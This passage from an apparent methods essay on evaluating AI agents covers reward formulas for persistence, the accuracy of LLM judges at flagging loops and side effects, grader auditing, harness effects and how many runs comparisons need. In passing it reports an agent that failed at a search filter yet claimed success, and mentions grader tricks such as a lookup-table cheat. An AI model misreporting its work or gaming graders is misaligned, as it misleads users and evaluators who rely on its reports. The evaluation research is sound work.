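On a task with ten subtasks, an agent that solves six in 12 calls gets a reward of 0.55. Solving seven in 40 calls gets 0.28, and solving one in a single call and then stopping gets 0.18. The reward discourages both continuing needlessly and quitting early, and *ASTRA* reports that using it kept training stable.

The formula may also discourage agents from diagnosing failures. If the first agent spent eight more calls finding the cause of a failure and solved a seventh subtask as a result, its reward would fall from 0.55 to 0.47, even though a user would probably prefer the extra subtask. The formula also doesn't account for what the agent reports at the end.

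The choice of weights may matter less than critics suggest. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) scores how faithfully coding agents build games from a written design by reading the code, replaying set scenarios and playing the game. Of 36 pairwise rankings, 30 stayed the same whatever the weights, and 34 did if each method kept at least half its normal weight. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were one pair that could change places, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better on replay and GPT-5.5 did better on the other two methods.

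But those three methods are all meant to measure the same thing, so it isn't surprising that they mostly agree. Measures of persistence can conflict, as with the paired solvable and unsolvable tasks, and then the ranking can depend on the weights.

The best compromise is probably to apply limits first and rank afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability but keep safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still do catastrophic harm in the other 1%. For persistence, an evaluator could set limits on false claims and the use of forbidden methods, rank only the agents that stay within them, and publish the profile with the ranking.

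### Who fills in the record

Rules can count steps, find identical calls and identify how most runs ended, and the grader can verify progress if someone saves copies of the environment during the run. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) also uses a rough signal of new information, such as whether a step produced a new source or newly extracted evidence. It treats repeated steps with little gain as a sign of stagnation, not as proof that the agent was wrong. This caution seems right, because a new source can be irrelevant and a familiar error message can settle a question. It usually takes a reader to tell whether a retry changed an assumption.

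Automatic readers can be tested against human labels for loops. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents using four models. Experts read each run and answered three yes-or-no questions: did the agent succeed, did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and did it go through a cycle of actions that made no progress toward the goal?

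Language models then acted as judges and answered the same questions. Each judge received the agent's actions and stated reasoning but only the final state of the web page. The table gives results for repetition when the judge received that page as structured text. Precision is the share of runs the judge flagged that the experts also flagged, and recall is the share of runs the experts flagged that the judge also flagged.

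| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 46.4% |

These figures are less impressive than they look because repetition was so common. The recall on each benchmark implies that the experts flagged about 584 of the 1,106 runs in the test set, or 53%. A judge that flagged every run would therefore have a precision of 53% and a recall of 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better, but it wrongly flagged about 115 of the 522 runs in which the experts saw no repetition. Its kappa for agreement with the experts is about 0.73. GPT-4o mini missed more than half of the repetitive runs.

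All of these judges are old, and current models may do better. How much room for improvement they have is unclear, because Lù and colleagues had a second person relabel only one group of runs and reported agreement only for success (89.3%). The labels also cover whole runs, and a judge that can tell a run contains a loop may not be able to find where the loop begins or decide whether each retry brought new information.

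The judges did far worse on side effects, where the highest precision was 14.1%. GPT-4o flagged about 77% of the 1,106 test runs, while the experts flagged only 72 (6.5%). An unnecessary action with possible side effects isn't quite the same as a forbidden one, but the result is a reason to check permissions with explicit rules where possible instead of a model judge.

Judges also tended to believe the agent. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A scorer should therefore use the grader's result to determine how the run ended, and use a judge only to classify what the agent said and checked.

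The grader needs auditing too. The benchmarks' official rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so a full sentence that named the park failed. If a scorer relied on such a rule, it would record a false claim when an agent answered correctly and reported success.

A judge can give the same answer every time it rereads a transcript and still be wrong. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra marked the same step in all three passes on 19 of 20 runs, yet the chance of success usually hadn't fallen at the steps the judges marked. Disagreements between experts in the HORIZON study by Wang and colleagues showed that human readers aren't a perfect standard either.

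A few habits should make labels more reliable. Huang and colleagues had their reviewers label episodes within a run and support each label with a quotation and a step number. A separate check then matched all 1,128 quoted fragments to the transcripts. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has people label bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones, which guards against treating everything in a failed run as a mistake. It also helps to label retries before learning the outcome, to limit hindsight bias.

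Rules could fill in what they can, a model could draft the other entries with step numbers, and people could check a sample. The evaluator should publish the agreement separately for each entry, because good agreement about endings doesn't show that the labels for changed assumptions are reliable.

### Conditions for comparing models

Even accurate records don't give a fair comparison if the models worked under different conditions. The harness can change both the scores and the gap between models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the models Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. In a minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, the figures were 34.9% and 34.4%. Devstral-2 would seem twice as good as DeepSWE-preview from the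 first comparison alone, and about equal to it from the second.

The two models should therefore have the same harness and the same budget, measured in a unit that is fair to both. A token limit penalises a model that writes out more reasoning, while a step limit lets it reason at length without using more of its budget.

The tasks should be the same for every model, or at least matched for difficulty, since hard tasks produce both more failures and longer runs. Cai and colleagues made their comparison of harnesses fair by fixing the budgets in their collection tasks before any run began and giving each harness the same tasks, grader and hidden list of valid items. But an agent had 30 steps to collect 10 items and 180 to collect 100, so the budget fell from 3 steps per item to 1.8. Any fall in success on the larger tasks may partly reflect the tighter budget.

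Evaluators also need evidence that each task is solvable. At minimum, a reference solution should pass the grader. Singh and colleagues also required that a capable agent succeed at least once without cheating. Unsolvable tasks belong in the paired tests of stopping described earlier. Evaluators should hide the grader from the agent to prevent tricks like the C compiler's lookup table.

One run per task is too few to detect a small improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of model, harness and sampling setting ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 transcripts. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. It still varied when the model always chose its most probable next token. Their calculations imply that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs,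 and a one-point gain about 36. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Scores on individual tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Anthropic's Opus had the same best score, so a table of best results would make the two models look equal.

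Measuring persistence probably takes more runs than measuring success, because a run with no failures adds nothing to the productive share. Two models' shares may also describe responses to different obstacles, because a strong model may fail only at the hardest points while a weak one fails everywhere.

An evaluator could reduce this problem by using the replay method that Shen and colleagues developed to start every model from the same recorded failure, with the same information and budget. In the sales task, each model would see the first eight steps and the message "invalid number", then have 32 steps to continue. However, a model may respond differently to a mistake in another model's transcript than to one of its own, so this test should supplement ordinary runs.
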